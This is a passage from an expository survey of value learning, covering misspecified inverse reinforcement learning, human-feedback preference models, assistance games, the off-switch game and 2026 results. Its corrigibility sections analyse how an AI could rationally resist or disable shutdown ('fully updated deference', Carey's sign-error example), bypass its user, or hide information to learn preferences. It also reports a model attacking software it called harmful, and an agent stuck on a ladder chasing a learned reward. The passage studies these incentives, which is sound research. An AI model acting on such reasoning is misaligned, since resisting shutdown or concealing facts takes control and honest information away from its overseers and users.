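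Payments like these can be arbitrarily large, so a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means two functions are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The same holds for errors about how actions affect the environment.

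These are worst-case results over every possible reward function, and few people have rewards like the ones in the room example. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors but better models reduced them. Builders therefore have reason to improve their models of people, but they cannot assume that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. The standard models also wrongly use a constant discount factor, while much behavioural research finds that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier attempts to model human error assumed that a person's behaviour stays fixed, although people learn.

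### Means, ends and human feedback

People's choices also reflect what they expect to happen later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

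A common method of learning from human feedback cannot tell these cases apart. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer clip A to clip B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards within the clips. This is the tea rule applied to clips. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the reward they expect after a clip ends. They prove that if the clips are single steps and the data are unlimited, the method learns the long-term value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

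Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. In one example, an agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 101, and returns to the common state. If a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them spent waiting, the agent earns an average of 1 per step by repeating it. But if the learned reward for the intermediate state is 2 instead of −1, staying there forever yields a learned reward of 2 per step, compared with 1.03 for repeating the cycle. An agent that maximizes the learned reward would therefore stay there, and its true reward would be −1 per step, the worst possible.

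Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned function gave high rewards for climbing the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never went on to the key.

### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argued that language models had largely solved the problem of specifying human values. He was addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Soares's paper. The paper's 2016 revision still said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett replied that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was already fairly good at this. He said it could tell people which outcomes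 were good or bad about as well as an average person, in answers that anyone could inspect.

MIRI's researchers answered that the hard part had always been making a system care about human values. Earlier writing supports them on this point, since Bostrom had separated understanding from motivation in 2014. Soares draws the same distinction in his paper's introduction, observing that people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. Barnett, who had not denied this, claimed that MIRI had also expected specifying the values to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed this part to be easier.

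Barnett seems to be right about ordinary cases. A language model can tell a happy person from a doll without a programmer listing the differences, and it would still recognise diamonds after learning about protons. But Soares was worried about a machine that searches for the highest-rated outcome among possibilities nobody has imagined. A function that matches human judgement on familiar outcomes may still give its highest rating to something terrible. Average human judgement also does not settle what people would want if they had more knowledge and time to think, which is what Christiano's criterion requires.

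Good moral judgement is not sufficient evidence of good motivation, even in a current model. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, grants that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way. However, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported that Claude Mythos 5 often said, when asked separately, that attacking a real software project would be harmful, yet still attacked when the institute replayed the test.

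Training on human feedback is meant to connect the two, but it does not produce a value learner in Bostrom's sense. Developers fit one reward function to people's comparisons and train the model to score well on it. The trained model need not have that function as its goal, or represent any uncertainty about what people want. If no more evidence were available, a single estimate could serve almost as well as a range of hypotheses, because an agent following Dewey's rule would maximise their average. But if the agent could still learn more, keeping several hypotheses open would give it a reason to ask questions. In ordinary feedback training, the developers decide when to collect more comparisons. The robot that Merker and colleagues built is closer to a value learner, since it keeps a distribution over reward functions and chooses its own questions to narrow it.

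## Learning values by working with a person: assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches what a person does. People who want help also explain, correct mistakes and answer questions. Assistance games model this exchange. The person and the machine both act, and they share a reward function that only the person knows.

### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard definition. In each round the world is in some state s, the person takes an action a_H, the machine takes an action a_R, and both score

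R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ encodes what the person wants. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the person knows its value. Both also see the state and each other's actions, and the machine has to choose its actions based on that evidence alone. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight.

As with Bostrom's envelope, the machine has a fixed goal, which is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own. A machine that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make them coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

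Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine needs only the current state and its current belief about θ to play optimally. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games in general, though it is still hard. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which a real person and machine cannot do.

In this game, a person who teaches the machine does better than one who just acts well while the machine watches. Suppose the person and the machine are making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the machine initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

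If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better, so an expert who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that treats the person as such an expert infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 but send a much better signal, because the machine infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

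Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the machine learned little about the rest. The teacher visited both good areas. Overall, machines that learned from the teacher did better. Designers should therefore not assume that experienced users are simply doing the task as well as they can.

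Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later summarised the approach in three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### The off-switch game

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition not to resist correction or shutdown by its operators. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

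The machine in the game can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the machine thinks the act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person knows the act's true worth and decides accordingly, they will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the machine off when it is worth −6. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 5, so the machine does best to wait and let the person control the switch.

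The general theorem is that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person decides rationally, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason as Good's theorem on free information, since the machine learns from the person's decision whether the act is worth doing.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

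0.5 × 10(1 − p) − 0.5 × 6p = 5 − 8p

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if p is below 0.375. At p = 0.5 the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 1. The machine has no reason to protect a switch that lightning could trip.

Whether the machine waits depends on its own confidence as well as the person's reliability. If it is 95% sure that the act is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.8p, so it waits only if p, the person's chance of error, is below about 0.03. If it is completely certain, any chance of error makes it bypass the person. Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

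A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, since people make fewer mistakes on important decisions. The paper's model of error uses the exponential rule from the tea example, which makes serious mistakes rarer. Even so, a machine with enough confidence in its own judgement, and little enough in the person's, will still act without waiting for the person's decision. Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want cannot pick out a useful act to propose. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more deferential and less useful, especially when it had many acts to choose from.

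### When the machine stops deferring

The off-switch game also leaves out an option. In the game, the machine can learn only from the person's decision, but the paper acknowledges that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example above, suppose doing this would tell the machine for certain whether the act is good but reduce the payoff by 0.5, to 4.5. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.2, so the machine would disable the switch.

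Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" generalises this point. The entry on it in Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes a machine that gives equal probability to three utility functions. The machine starts serving one of them and sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button, which it takes as evidence that this function is wrong. It might then let them shut it down, since they know which of the other two is right. But it could do better by avoiding shutdown, studying the programmers until it knows the answer, and then serving the right function itself. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

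The machine's resistance might do little harm if it would end up with the right values, but its learning rule could lead it to the wrong ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people until they answer "red", and none afterwards. The builders cannot easily correct the learning rule, since the machine would protect it like any other bad value criterion.

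One possible remedy is to make the machine believe that it cannot learn any more by observing people. Arbital points out that this would undermine the machine's reason for deferring to people, which is that their behaviour reflects the right utility function. If their behaviour does reflect it, the machine can learn by observing them.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how one programming error can have the same effect. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers get a sign wrong, so that the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Averaged over all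 cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the person can gain at most.

A shutdown button does not help if the faulty machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action, shut the machine down if it disobeys, and expect to gain 0.9. But this protection fails if the machine can avoid situations where the button works. Carey says a wrong prior causes the same problem. In the off-switch example, a machine that gives −6 a probability of zero must interpret every press as a mistake. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. *Human Control* (2023), a later review, found no algorithm that reliably gave a system an incentive to accept correction, even across plausible toy examples.

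According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replies that the machine starts from a weak prior over utility functions and converges gradually, so it would allow shutdown for the reasons the original paper gives. On this view, the paperclip machine is badly designed. A realistic prior would include the possibility that people do not want paperclips at all, and a realistic model of people would allow for error about how their behaviour relates to their values. A machine with both would not become 95% sure without good reason.

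This solves the cases in which the builders left out the right hypothesis, provided they can build a broad enough prior. Carey doubts that they can, because no computer can reason over every possible value function, and the approximations it would use instead could contain errors. Even with a broad prior, the machine is not guaranteed to converge on the right answer, because the outcome still depends on the builders' assumptions about human error, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. A machine is easier to correct while it remains uncertain, which could be very useful during development, but this does not replace a shutdown mechanism that works when the builders' assumptions are wrong.

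### When each side sees different things

In the standard game, both players see the whole state of the world, and θ is the only thing the person knows that the machine does not. In a partially observable off-switch game, each player may also know facts that the other does not, so the machine may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

Suppose a machine buys train tickets for a person. The machine knows whether today's train is the express or the scenic one, and the person knows whether they are in a hurry. The express is worth 10 to someone in a hurry and −2 to someone who isn't. The scenic train is worth −6 to someone in a hurry and 10 to someone who isn't. All four combinations are equally likely. The machine can ask "Shall I buy the ticket?" but cannot say which train it is.

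If the machine always asks, the person always does best to say yes, because a ticket's average value is positive whether or not they are in a hurry. Asking then prevents no mistakes, and the expected value is 3. The best plan is to buy express tickets without asking and ask only about scenic ones, so that the person can infer which train it is from whether they are asked. This raises the expected value to 4.5, but the machine now buys without asking half the time, including sometimes when the person would have refused. If it could name the train, it would always ask, and the expected value would be 5. Real assistants can usually name the train, but they may know other things that are much harder to convey.

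Private information can also give a machine a reason to hide things, which researchers call observation interference. Suppose a driver slightly prefers one of two routes, the machine doesn't know which, and the first route has a bad traffic jam today. If the machine reports the jam, the driver will take the second route whatever their preference, and the machine learns nothing about that preference. If it hides the jam, the driver's choice reveals the preference, and the benefit of knowing it over many later trips may outweigh today's delay. The incentive disappears if the driver can say which route they prefer.

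Neither machine optimizes for approval or for a goal of its own. Sharing a reward function with the person removes conflicts of interest, but the person can still lose control over particular decisions.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In this game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 point each time either does so incorrectly.

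PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from acting.

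AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations of a game. That search requires predicting each move's reward and what will happen next, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each position, predict what the person will do next, suggest actions, and estimate future reward. The search uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty.

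The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Models that assumed people build as efficiently as possible worked much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with search gave the best results.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, as a code-completion tool does. The other was the same model after further training to imitate an expert human assistant. They did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single step in isolation. The first three columns of figures come from houses built with the simulated person, and the last gives real people's average helpfulness rating.

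| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human study, 16 participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of the three rated assistants. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

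The experiment shows that a machine can usefully infer a goal from a vast number of possibilities while it works. It does not test the harder parts of value learning, because every goal was an arrangement of blocks, the training houses gave the assistant a suitable prior, and the reward function was known except for the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as actions, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The judge's standard would then replace the blueprint, and the developers would have to get that standard right.

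### Two results from July 2026

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no theoretical guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simpler, repeated game. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change between rounds, but not in response to what the person or the assistant does.

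The person and the assistant have to develop a shared code, since the person's actions both earn reward and signal to the assistant what to do. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players and compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what that pair would earn. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the players agree on a codebook beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

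The guarantee holds only if both the person and the assistant follow the algorithm. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in the original game it had to infer the reward function from behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have therefore solved a coordination problem more than a value-learning problem. They leave open the case where both the person and the assistant have private information.

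*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games in which a single action can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants shape A, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.2 and assumes the person is ignoring the robot. The person puts a block at the side, which the robot considers the only good move for shape A and one of two equally good moves for shape B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of shape A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the robot still expects shape B and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side, which also makes shape B. Whenever the robot's initial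 probability for shape A is below one third, the person cannot get shape A, however rationally they act.

A robot that expects the person to teach avoids this. Someone who wanted shape B would put the first block on top, because that rules out shape A. A block at the side must therefore mean shape A, and the robot becomes certain of this as long as it initially gave shape A a probability above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives optimal play whenever each goal has its own signalling action and sending the signal does not reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions and finds the strategies quickly.

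The result assumes an almost perfectly rational person who also thinks about how the robot will interpret each move. If someone who wants shape B carelessly starts at the side, the robot will build shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives people more control. By "corrigible" they mean that the person can steer the robot to any goal on its list. The person still can't steer it to a goal it has ruled out, so Carey's problem remains.

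### Whether there is a utility function to learn

All these models assume that the person has some reward function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that being unsure which utility function a person has differs from being unsure whether they have one. Assistance games can represent only the first kind. For example, a machine might be unsure whether someone gives liberty a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 against equality, while being certain that some weight is correct.

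Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function always ranks one outcome above another or rates them exactly equal. If Berlin is right, neither is correct for some conflicts between values, so the function the machine is trying to learn does not exist, and more data about people's choices would not help.

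The best reply is to drop the complete ranking. A machine could keep several standards of value, reject any option that is worse than another by every standard, and leave the rest unranked. Spizzirri accepts that this represents values better but thinks it only postpones the problem. The machine still has to act, so it must weigh the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time, which would be impractical on a large scale.

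That criticism seems too strong for many decisions. A machine can reject a plan that destroys both liberty and equality without settling how the two compare, and it could ask questions only about important choices where the standards disagree. People also have to act when their values conflict, and if Berlin is right, they have no correct weights to use either. But a machine designed this way would lose the guarantees described above. The off-switch theorem and both results from 2026 rely on comparing options by a single number, so they do not show that a machine without such a number would defer to anybody.
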